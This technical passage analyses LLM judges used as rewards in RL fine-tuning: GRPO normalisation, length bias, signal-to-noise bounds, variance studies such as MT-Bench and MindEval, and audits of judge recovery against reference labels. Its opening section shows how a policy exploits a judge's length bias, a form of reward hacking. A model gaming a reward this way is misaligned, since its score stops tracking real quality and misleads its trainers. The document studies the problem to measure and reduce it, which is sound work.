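| 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.77 SD (116 words) |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 3.9 SD (580 words) |
| 10 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 3.35 | 7.7 SD (1,160 words) |

After ten rounds, the policy's quality has improved by a full point, but its average score has risen by more than three points and its answers are over a thousand words longer. Most of the score increase comes from a bias that moved single scores by only a few tenths of a point.

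No real bias stays linear over that range. The original samples rarely differed from the average length by more than two SDs, so nobody measured what happens at seven. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, where optimisation leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were related. It compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate. At some point extra length will make answers worse. But as long as the bias continues, selection keeps favouring longer answers until another SD of length lowers quality by 0.3 points, enough to cancel the bonus.

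The spread may also shrink from one round to the next. If the fine-tuned policy reproduced the distribution of the winners exactly, the quality variance would fall by 13% and the length variance by 29% in one round. Length and quality, uncorrelated in the original samples, would have a correlation of −0.24 among the winners, because short answers need higher quality to win than long ones do. As a result, the judge's within-prompt correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.39 in the second round. An audit of the original policy therefore becomes outdated during training, even if the judge never changes.

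### What group normalisation keeps and what it amplifies

In GRPO, a sample's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's SD. Subtracting the mean removes the judge offset but not the feature bias. In the example, an answer one SD better than average has an expected advantage of about 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.50, while an answer one SD longer than average has an expected advantage of about 0.75. Training therefore rewards an SD of length more strongly than an SD of quality.

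Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that the division makes the squared advantages in a group of G samples add up to G − 1, unless every sample has the same score. For a group of eight, the total is 7 whether the scores range from 1 to 10 or from 8.0 to 8.1.

They work out the case in which seven of eight samples have equal scores and the eighth is higher by one step of size δ:

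- The group mean is δ/8 above the seven equal scores.
- The top sample is therefore 7δ/8 above the mean, and each of the others is δ/8 below it.
- The squared differences add up to 7δ²/8. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives an SD of δ/√8.
- The top sample's advantage is (7δ/8) ÷ (δ/√8) = 2.47, and each of the others has −0.35.

Dividing by the SD cancels the size of the gap between scores, so one answer scored 8.1 among seven scored 8.0 gets the same advantage as one scored 10 among seven scored 1. This calculation uses G − 1 as the denominator of the variance and ignores the 0.0001 that the software adds to the SD to avoid dividing by zero.

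Judge noise can easily produce a one-point difference in score. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives each one a 9 with 5% probability and an 8 otherwise. In 66% of such groups, all eight scores are the same and the group has no effect on training. In another 28%, exactly one answer gets a 9, and training pushes the policy towards that answer with an advantage of 2.47, although it is no better than the others.

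Li and colleagues encountered this problem while training a model to recommend films from Reddit threads. One possible reward for a film was the share of responders who had named it. A film that appeared in only one of the eight generated lists produced the same advantage whether one of 40 responders had named it or all 40 had. Rewards of 0 or 1 are much safer. For a group of eight with at least one hit and one miss, the SD must lie between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it can change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51. Li and colleagues describe the amplification of fractional rewards as a worst case rather than a typical outcome. Most judges give graded scores, which carry more of this risk than 0-or-1 rewards.

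Dividing by the SD also has a theoretical justification. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats the division as an adaptive step size. It shows that when a prompt's rewards vary little, the curvature of its training objective is also small. The slope then changes slowly as the policy changes, so training can take a larger step on that prompt without overshooting. The proof of faster convergence assumes that each question has one correct answer, that rewards are 0 or 1 and free of error, that training uses exact gradients, and that different prompts do not interfere with each other. Under those conditions a rare success on a hard question is real information and deserves a large weight, but a rare high score from a judge may be a grading error. In the paper's training runs, dividing by the SD helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no clear difference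 for one with 7 billion.

An alternative is to divide by the SD of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. Li and colleagues show that a group's total squared advantage is then proportional to the variance of its own rewards, so groups with tiny reward differences have little influence. But this does not remove a feature bias. Suppose the policy's samples on a second prompt are almost equally good, with a quality SD of 0.02, while length and noise vary as before. The score variance is 0.1204, compared with 0.16 on the first prompt, and the judge's correlation with quality is only 0.06. Batch scaling would still give this group 75% of the first group's weight, because the judge's errors keep the scores spread out even when the samples barely differ in quality.

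### The chance that an advantage has the right sign

A judge's scores must at least give each advantage the right sign, since the sign determines whether training makes the sample more or less likely. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give a formula for how often this happens:

chance of the correct sign = Φ(√SNR ÷ √(1 − 1/G))

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

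The observed gap between a sample and the group mean is its true gap plus the sample's own error minus the group's average error. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the difference between the sample's error and the average error has variance σ²(1 − 1/G). This is slightly less than σ² because the sample's own error is part of the average. The observed gap has the wrong sign when this difference is opposite in sign to the true gap and larger in magnitude. The formula gives the chance that the sign is correct for a sample whose true quality is exactly one SD from the group mean. Zheng and colleagues calculate the following values for groups of eight.

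| SNR | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

The estimated chance of getting the correct sign depends heavily on what counts as error. In the example, a team that counted only judge noise would calculate an SNR of 0.04 ÷ 0.03 = 1.33 and an 89% chance of the correct sign. If it also counted the length bias, the SNR would be 0.04 ÷ 0.12 = 0.33 and the chance 73%. Averaging eight scores per sample would raise the first chance above 99.9%, but the second only to 76%.

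Even 73% is optimistic, because most samples are closer to the group mean than one SD. Over all samples in the example, the sign is correct 67% of the time, the same as the chance of ordering a pair correctly. Zheng and colleagues call their figures a best case for this reason, and also because real errors are correlated among answers to the same prompt and include systematic biases such as length bias.

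Their experiments show how far repeat scores can understate the error. They had judges grade travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes, and they rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept its content the same. Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero always gave an identical input the same score, so its judge noise was zero, but its scores had a variance of up to 1.72 on a ten-point scale across the rewritten versions. If the SNR had been calculated from the repeat scores alone, it would have been infinite, and the formula would have predicted that the sign would be correct every time.

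### The RAGEN-2 bound

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, study the training of models that act over several turns, and they ask how much of each update is signal. Their signal-to-noise ratio concerns the gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy. It is the size of the true average gradient divided by the typical error of the estimate from G samples. They prove that:

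gradient SNR ≤ √G × √(reward variance within the prompt) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward noise. The proof assumes that the samples are independent, that training subtracts the true average reward for the prompt, and that each reward is a fixed value for that sample plus noise that averages to zero. The fixed value limits the size of the gradient and the noise sets a minimum error, so the ratio of gradient to error has a ceiling. The ceiling is low when a prompt's rewards hardly vary relative to the noise.

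For a judge, "a fixed value for that sample" includes feature bias as well as quality, so the bias counts as signal in the bound. In the example with eight samples, the length bias raises the ceiling from 4.3 to 6.5 (√8 × 0.40 ÷ 0.173), even though it makes the judge worse at ranking quality.

A high ceiling also doesn't guarantee any signal. The reward variance includes the noise, so it can never be less than σ². Even a judge that gave random scores, with a true signal of zero, would have a ceiling of √8, or about 2.8. A team can therefore use the bound to identify groups that are too noisy, but not to confirm that a group is good.

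Wang and colleagues derive a related result for GRPO's division by the SD. The minimum squared error of the normalised gradient is proportional to σ² ÷ reward variance, so noise makes up more of the update on prompts with little variation. This ratio is 0.19 in the example, and would rise to 0.75 if the stable sample variance fell from 0.13 to 0.01 with the same noise. The ratio cannot exceed 1, again because the reward variance includes the noise.

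They use the theory to justify a filter that updates the policy only on the prompts whose rewards vary most. They tested it on tasks with automatic rewards, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where variation in reward mostly reflects variation in success. With a biased judge, the same filter could concentrate training on the prompts where length has the most influence on the ranking. Suppose the policy's samples on another prompt vary twice as much in length and the quality spread is still 0.2. The score variance rises from 0.16 to 0.43, so the filter would rank this prompt far above the original one, even though the judge's correlation with quality on it is 0.30 instead of 0.50.

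## What repeated-scoring studies measured

Zhu and colleagues published one of the fullest breakdowns of judge scores by source. Five models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered the same questions and graded one another's answers. On MT-Bench, each model wrote ten answers to each of the 80 questions. All five judges scored every answer once, at temperature zero or the closest setting the provider supported, which gave 4,000 scores per model.

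The second benchmark, MindEval, scores mental health support from 1 to 5. Each model held five separate ten-turn sessions with a simulated patient in each of 50 scenarios, so a "sample" here is a whole session. The judges produced 1,250 scores per model.

| Benchmark and quantity | Qwen | Llama | GPT-5.2 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: average score | 7.13 | 7.87 | 8.72 | 8.75 | 8.61 |
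| Question variance | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Sample variance | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Judge offset variance | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual variance | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |
| MindEval: average score | 2.48 | 3.40 | 3.93 | 3.85 | 4.43 |
| Scenario variance | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Sample variance | 0.100 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
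| Judge offset variance | 0.523 | 0.280 | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| Residual variance | 0.159 | 0.069 | 0.207 | 0.103 | 0.061 |

Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance components separately for each model, so the question variance combines a question's general difficulty with the model's own strengths and weaknesses. The judge offset variance measures how far apart the five judges' average scores for that model are. The residual contains everything else, including judge noise.

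### Differences between models and among one model's answers

The five models' average scores on MT-Bench have a variance of 0.50, which is 1.9 times the variance in scores across Qwen's answers to the same question (its sample variance) and 6.6 times GPT-5.2's. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.71 points between models, 0.52 for Qwen and 0.28 for GPT-5.2. On MindEval, the variance between models is 0.54, which is 5 times Qwen's sample variance and about 270 times Claude's.

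These ratios depend heavily on which models are in the pool. Most of the 0.50 comes from the low averages of Qwen and Llama. The averages of GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude have a variance of 0.005, so GPT-5.2's answers to a single question differ far more than the three models' averages do.

The choice of judge matters just as much. The variance of the five models' average scores is 1.33 when Claude is the only judge and 0.004 when Qwen is. A team that trains with one judge can't assume that the panel's figure applies to that judge.

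Creative tasks give a similar range. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) attributes 41% of the variance in originality to the choice of model and 11% to differences among one model's responses, a ratio of 3.9. For fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas, the shares are 51% and 34%, a ratio of 1.5. The four reported components of originality add up to 100% without a separate term for scoring noise, so any such noise would count as variation within a model.

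### Why two models appear to have no sample variance

Zhu and colleagues interpret the falling sample variance on MT-Bench as a sign that stronger models write more consistent answers, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may reduce the variance further. The MindEval results only partly fit this explanation, because GPT-5.2 scores higher than Llama but has more than twice its sample variance.

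A scoring ceiling could also hide differences. With Gemini as the judge, MT-Bench scores averaged 9.88 out of 10 for Gemini's own answers, 9.71 for GPT-5.2's and 9.62 for Claude's. The 95% interval around Gemini's average is ±0.06, which with 80 questions implies a total variance below 0.1, including differences between questions.

The ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It should also compress the residual variance, but Claude's is 0.830 and GPT-5.2's is 0.564, though their average scores are almost the same. Gemini's sample variance is also small on MindEval, where its average is well below the maximum. But a MindEval score covers ten turns, so some of the differences between single replies average out.

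The third possible cause is the excessive subtraction described earlier, which happens when judges are unusually strict or lenient on particular questions. With five judges, it lowers the estimated sample variance by about a fifth of the judge-by-question variance. If that variance made up 0.50 of Claude's 0.830 residual, a true sample variance of 0.10 would produce an estimate of zero.

The published components limit how large this effect can be. If the entire residual were judge-by-question disagreement, the true sample variance would be at most about 0.13 for Gemini, 0.17 for Claude, 0.19 for GPT-5.2 (instead of 0.076) and 0.56 for Qwen. The Qwen figure is slightly more than the variance between the five models. The real values should be lower because the residual also contains noise, but the data do not show how much lower.

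### The reliability of a single score

Treating the whole residual as noise gives a rough reliability for one judge's score of one GPT-5.2 answer on MT-Bench:

0.076 ÷ (0.076 + 0.564) = 0.12

A judge with this reliability would put two random answers to the same question in the same order as their long-run average scores 61% of the time. The same calculation gives a reliability of 0.15 for Qwen and 0.17 for Llama.

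These estimates are probably too low, because the residual includes judge-by-question and judge-by-answer disagreement as well as judge noise. Judge-by-question disagreement does not affect how one judge ranks the answers to a question. Judge-by-answer disagreement is a judge's particular reaction to an answer, such as disliking its wordiness more than the other judges do. It recurs each time the judge rescores the answer, so for a single judge it belongs to the stable sample variance.

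*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, gives some idea of how large the noise might be. One judge scored the same outputs ten times at temperature zero, and three judges scored the same outputs once each. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeat scores had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric, while scores from different judges had a standard deviation of 0.100 to 0.221. The noise variance was therefore about 6% to 18% of the variance between judges. The judges also ranked the outputs differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, so they did not differ only in leniency.

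The next table shows what GPT-5.2's reliability would be if noise made up a fifth of the residual on MT-Bench. The one-fifth share is an assumption, because the benchmarks differ and *MÖVE*'s variance between judges includes the judges' offsets.

| Assumed content of the 0.564 residual | Stable sample variance for one judge | Judge noise variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All noise | 0.076 | 0.564 | 0.12 |
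| One fifth noise, the rest judge-by-question | 0.166 | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| One fifth noise, the rest judge-by-answer | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0.82 |

In the second row, removing the judge-by-question disagreement from the noise also corrects the subtraction, which raises the sample variance from 0.076 to 0.166. The third row has the highest reliability, but the judges agree on only 0.076 of the 0.527 stable variance. The rest comes from what individual judges reward or penalise, which could reflect insight or bias.

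In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the same texts. In one variance decomposition, systematic differences between providers accounted for 33.4% of the variance and the residual for 32.2%. According to the paper, this residual contains both noise and consistent differences in how particular models interpret particular texts.

### Rotating the judges

Zhu and colleagues studied how best to allocate a limited number of judge calls on a benchmark. With one judge and one answer per question, judge offsets account for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score. Their solution is to rotate judges, as described earlier.

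The table below compares three ways to allocate five calls per question on MT-Bench. The error variance is for GPT-5.2's average score and is calculated from the components above. The last column shows how often a simulated leaderboard ranked a different model first than the full panel did.

| Method | Answers per question | Error variance | Different winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random judge for each answer | 5 | 0.0024 | 33% |
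| All five judges for each answer | 1 | 0.0024 | 27% |
| Rotation, one judge for each answer | 5 | 0.0016 | 20% |

Rotation does best because it cancels the offsets and averages over five different answers. Using all five judges on one answer also cancels the offsets, but leaves the full variance of that answer in the result. When a single judge scored everything, the leaderboard had a different winner in 51% of simulations. Extra calls did not help because they left the judge's biases unchanged.

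Rotating judges is a poor way to rank samples because it brings the judges' offsets back into the comparison. The most lenient judge, Gemini, scored GPT-5.2's answers 1.80 points higher on average than the harshest, Qwen. This gap is more than six times the standard deviation of GPT-5.2's samples.

Under the rough assumption that the residual is all noise, rotation reduces the samples' share of within-prompt score variance from 12% to 8%. Repeated scoring by each answer's original judge would remove the noise but leave the offset variance of 0.339, so the samples' share could rise only to about 18%.

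If all five judges score every sample instead, the offsets cancel and averaging cuts the residual variance to a fifth. The reliability rises to 0.40 and the chance of ordering two answers correctly to 72%. This takes five calls per sample. The extra calls are wasteful for a benchmark, where scoring a new answer is more useful than rescoring an old one, but they are helpful when the team wants to compare individual samples.

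Using one judge for all the samples also cancels out any constant preference the judge has for the policy being trained. On MindEval, Claude scored its own sessions 0.41 points above the panel average and every other model's sessions below it. Such self-preference could change a leaderboard, but it would affect the ranking of Claude's own samples only if it were stronger for some of them than for others.

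### What other repeated designs can isolate

Other studies repeat different parts of the process. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025; not the Wang who led *RAGEN-2*) studies answers with a checkable result, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

| Study | Answers per model and prompt | Scores per answer | Can it separate samples from judge noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 10 or 5 | One from each of five judges | Only approximately |
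| *Office Comprehension Benchmark* | 3 | Three, each from a vote of three judges | Yes, for a whole run |
| Yagubyan | 1 | 50 from each of two judges | No, it has no repeated samples |
| Messing | 1 | Up to eight from each judge and wording | No, it has no repeated samples |
| Wang | Up to about 1,000 | One check of correctness | It has no judge noise |

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* comes closest to the design a training team needs. It repeated both the responses and the gradings for 120 questions about office documents. The two quantities it labels "Var" are standard deviations of whole-run accuracy, in percentage points. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the standard deviation was 0.45 across responses and 0.15 across repeat gradings. The corresponding figures were 0.25 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.7, and 0.37 and 0.18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

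The reported factor of 1.6 to 3.1 is a ratio of standard deviations. The variance between responses was about 3 to 9 times the variance from judge noise. If errors on different questions are independent, averaging over the 120 questions reduces both variances by the same factor, so the ratio also applies to a typical single response. After subtracting the noise remaining in each average, the reliability is about 0.90 for GPT-5.5, 0.80 for Gemini and 0.71 for Claude.

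The grading method probably contributes to these high values. Experts divided each reference answer into claims, about 45 per question, and three judges voted on whether a response made each claim. Checking for a single claim is easier than grading a whole answer from 1 to 10, and noise in individual verdicts partly cancels across the claims. The method gives less information about qualities that the experts' claims do not cover.

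In the same data, the three models' accuracies were 59.35%, 56.83% and 45.75%, a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Scaling the run-level figures up to a single question gives a standard deviation of about 4.8 points among GPT-5.5's responses, 3.9 among Gemini's and 2.6 among Claude's. By this rough comparison, the variance between models is about 2 to 8 times the variance within a prompt, close to the range for Qwen and GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench.

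This calculation weights every question equally, and three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval extends from about half to six times the estimate. The developers also collected the responses from public chat products over nearly seven weeks, so updates to those products could have added to the differences.

Yagubyan's 50 repeat scores give a much better estimate of noise. Across both judges, 55.3% of the variance was between questions and 44.7% was between repeat scores. The variance between repeat scores corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.60 points on a ten-point scale. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability across all the questions and answers, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

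These figures overstate how well the judges separate answers to the same question. The study had two answers per question, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. After averaging 50 scores per answer, the typical gap between the two was 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, and noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.1. With a noise standard deviation of 0.60, scoring each answer once would put the two in the right order 66% of the time if their true gap were 0.36, and 59% of the time if it were 0.19.

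Yagubyan collected the scores at temperature one, which adds noise. In a separate test of pairwise verdicts, lowering the temperature to zero cut the share of trials that disagreed with the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The 44.7% figure therefore depends on the temperature as well as the judge.

Wang gives the strongest evidence that samples can differ greatly in quality. Wang uses "prediction noise" for the variation in results when a model answers the same question again, and "data noise" for the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise is the quality spread that a training team wants the judge to detect.

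When Wang compared two models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, prediction noise typically contributed more than twice as much to the standard error as data noise did. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, it contributed about six times as much in a comparison of two training runs from the same starting point. Comparing models on the same questions reduces data noise because it removes any difficulty that affects both models equally.

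Wang also finds that a model's success rates on different questions often fit a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's overall accuracy. The variance of this distribution is p(1 − p) ÷ 2, which is half the total variance of a right-or-wrong score. The other half is variance among samples for the same question. For a model with 50% accuracy, this within-prompt variance is 0.125. If the accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the between-model variance is 0.01.

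On such tasks, one model's samples differ more in correctness than the models differ in average accuracy. So for maths and code, it is unsafe to assume that a policy's samples are much closer in quality than a group of models are. The assumption is better supported for conversational answers, but the evidence consists of judge scores, which may miss differences experts would notice.

### Why the studies rank the sources differently

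A source of variance can be large in a single score but irrelevant to the comparison an evaluator wants to make. The next table applies GPT-5.2's variance components on MT-Bench to three purposes. The benchmark column assumes 80 questions with one answer each, all scored by one randomly chosen judge. The last column again treats the residual as noise.

| Source | Share of variance in a single score | Share in the benchmark average | Share when one judge ranks samples |
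|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 39% | 2% | 0% |
| Judge offset | 21% | 96% | 0% |
| Sample | 5% | Less than 1% | 12% |
| Residual | 35% | 2% | 88% |

The judge offset is the largest error in the benchmark average because it is the same in every score, while the other errors average out over 80 questions. The sample term contributes very little to the benchmark average, but it is the only part of the last column that the ranking is meant to detect.

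Messing's results belong with the benchmark column. Four models each gave one response to each of 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and three judges decided whether the responses were safe. Removing three refusals left 141 prompt-response pairs. Messing treats each pair as one item, so the item variance combines the prompt's difficulty, the model's ability and random variation in that particular response. No analysis of these data could isolate the variance among one model's responses to the same prompt.

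In Messing's analysis, the choice of judge accounts for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating. Differences between items in the same hazard category add 20.8%, disagreement between judges about particular items 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the grading instructions affects each judge's scores 12.4%. Judge noise contributes less than 0.5%, although Messing notes that it is large for individual items. The full design has 141 items, five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, so averaging divides the noise variance by at least 16,920 but the variance between judges by only three. The 0.5% would therefore be a serious underestimate of the noise in a single training reward.

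Anand argues that only adding judges can reduce the effect of a judge's preference for a particular system on benchmark results. Adding questions does not help, because the preference affects that system's scores on all of them. When the samples all come from one policy, a constant preference of this kind cancels out, and the team has more to gain from reducing the noise in each score.

The relative sizes of the sources of variance also depend on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark scored with an answer key instead of a judge, Messing attributes about 80% of the variance of the average score to differences between questions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study, finds that the choice of judge explains 43.8% of the variance in scores for summaries but only 0.6% for machine translation, where language explains 32.5%. Even on a single task,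 the relative sizes can change with the temperature used to generate answers. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, Wang finds that prediction noise is larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stays about the same.

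## What audits against reference labels found

Repeat scores cannot show whether a judge separates samples by quality. To test this, Landesberg compared a judge's scores with reference labels on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

Each prompt had four main candidate answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two of them under the same standing instructions and a third under different ones, and the larger Llama 405B wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 at temperature zero. The data already contained a reference label between 0 and 1 for each answer.

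### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

Across all 20,000 answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels. Teams usually check this global correlation. The within-prompt correlation, calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from both scores and labels, was 0.27, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.30.

The two figures differ because most of the variance lies between prompts: 74% of it for the judge's scores and 81% for the labels. The published figures show how much agreement about prompts contributes, because the global correlation is the sum of two terms:

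global correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt correlation + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

The second term is 0.06, so agreement about prompts accounts for the other 0.41. GPT-5's global correlation would still have been 0.41 if it had ranked the answers to each prompt at random, and would have been 0.63 if its within-prompt correlation had been perfect. Landesberg sketches a proof that, in general, any global correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery, from none of the possible gain to all of it.

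The selection results were weak. GPT-5's highest-scoring answer had the highest label on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random selection. Selecting these answers achieved 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over random selection, a measure called recovery.

### Ties

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and it gave the same score to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Only 16.1% of those pairs had equal labels. Where neither the scores nor the labels tied, they agreed on the better answer 67.6% of the time. Counting each unresolved tie as a coin flip lowers the agreement to 55.2%.

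Ties were even more common for the top score, which at least two answers shared on 99% of prompts, so the final choice nearly always involved a random draw. A third of all pairs still had different scores, so most of those differences must have come from weaker answers that scored below a shared top score. A judge can still help by ruling out weaker answers. For example, if quality is normally distributed, a judge that always identified the worst of four answers and tied the other three would have a recovery of one third.

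With normally distributed quality and no ties, recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27% here. Landesberg attributes the six-point shortfall to ties and to departures from the normal model. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 57.6% with a continuous scale, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. A 20-level scale therefore reduces recovery only slightly if the judge uses the levels to separate answers to the same prompt, but GPT-5 mostly did not.

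Another test rounded GPT-5's scores to 20 levels and found the same recovery as before, 20.7% on a subset of 3,741 prompts. The scores had only about 20 levels to begin with, so rounding could remove almost no detail. The test therefore gives little support to Landesberg's conclusion that coarse scores are not the whole problem.

### Easy answers make a judge look better

The dataset also has a fifth answer to each prompt, which Llama 3.3 70B wrote to be unhelpful. Including this answer greatly changes the results.

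| Measure | Four similar answers | With the unhelpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on untied pairs | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

The judge was no better than before at choosing among the four similar answers. It agreed with the labels on 98.2% of untied pairs that included an unhelpful answer, but still on only 67.6% of the others. With five answers, four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful one, but these make up roughly two thirds of the comparisons counted, because the measure excludes ties and most ties are between similar answers. Recovery rises because random selection now picks the unhelpful answer a fifth of the time, and avoiding it raises the judge's score.

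Very bad answers in a benchmark can raise a judge's agreement with the reference labels by widening the range of quality, the reverse of range restriction. A published agreement figure can therefore reflect the benchmark's worst answers more than the judge's skill. A policy in training may rarely write answers that bad.

### Five judges and a rough threshold

Landesberg repeated the audit with five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

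| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

Every judge had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. Recovery was within about six points of the within-prompt correlation, much as the normal model predicts. Claude recovered slightly more than GPT-4.1-mini despite a lower correlation, but the four-point difference could easily be due to chance on 500 prompts.

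GPT-5.2 did far better than the others, including GPT-5 in the main test. It may be a better judge, but it may also score answers much like whatever produced the reference labels. Landesberg used the labels as they came with the data and does not explain how they were made, so readers cannot rule out the second explanation from the paper. In two smaller tests in the same paper, GPT-5.2 supplies the labels.

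From these data, Landesberg estimates that 50% recovery requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 and 75% recovery requires about 0.76. The paper suggests 0.4 as roughly the point where best-of-four selection becomes useful, but recovery rises gradually, with no jump at 0.4. The estimates also overstate recovery for weak judges. By these estimates, a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, but GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

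### One policy's own samples

The four answers to each prompt in the main benchmark came from three different combinations of model and instructions, so some of the variation within a prompt comes from differences between those combinations. Only a small pilot tested the case that matters for training, in which one model writes all the answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four new answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 provided the reference labels. The global correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. GPT-4.1-mini picked the best answer 27.4% of the time, and recovery was 2.2%.

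These numbers come from only 24 prompts, which can establish very little. If a judge chose at random among four answers with normally distributed quality, its measured recovery on 24 prompts would have a standard error of about 17 points. The pilot's recovery therefore has a 95% interval of very roughly −32% to 36%. The same calculation for 5,000 prompts gives a margin of 2.3 points, close to the 2.2-point margin of the main benchmark's published interval (18.9% to 23.3%). The interval for the pilot's within-prompt correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.49. The pilot cannot distinguish a useless judge from one that does better than GPT-5 did in the main test.

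Another result suggests that the mismatch between a correlation of 0.29 and almost no recovery may not be pure chance. When Landesberg tested the very cheap GPT-4.1-nano against GPT-5.2's labels, the smaller model also had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, and its recovery was 2%. GPT-5-mini had a correlation of 0.54 and a recovery of 52% in the same test. The paper does not report the number of prompts, so this is also weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from a correlation.

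### Why rescaling the scores does not help

Teams often calibrate a judge by converting its scores to the scale of the reference labels. A common method is isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the average label of answers that received about that score, while ensuring that a higher score never maps to a lower value. This can correct a judge that is too lenient or that bunches its scores at one end of the scale.

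Isotonic calibration cannot improve the choice of answer because it never reverses the order of two scores. If one answer scores 90 and another 80, the first stays ahead or the two become tied. If both score 90, they receive the same new value. Across the five judges, calibration raised the global correlation by 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points.

A calibration that also uses the length of each answer can change the order of those answers. In Landesberg's test, it raised average recovery by 2.6 points but lowered agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points. These results make more sense if length was a weak clue to the labels than if, as the paper says, it breaks ties without tracking quality. Tied pairs are hard to separate, so getting slightly more than half of them right would raise recovery while lowering average agreement on untied pairs, which now include them. The paper's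 explanation cannot be quite right because random selection was already breaking those ties, and replacing one uninformative rule with another would not raise recovery on average.

### Repeating the scores

Landesberg also had the judge score each answer to 500 prompts five times. Averaging the five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the new top-scoring answers evidently led for reasons other than quality. The 48.4% baseline is far above the 31.6% in the main benchmark, so only the change is informative.

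A procedure that needs fewer calls to the judge achieved nearly the same improvement. It scores every answer once and stops if the leader is at least 10 points ahead. Otherwise it rescores only the top two, up to a limit of three scores. In a simulation on the same data, this took 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20 and reached 51.0% accuracy. Asking the judge to reason before scoring lowered accuracy from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts and used more than 40 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

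### Comparing answers directly

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to pick the better one. To test this, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers head to head, with ties allowed, and compared the verdicts with its separate scores for the same answers.

| Method | Tied pairs | Agreement, ties as coin flips | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
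| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

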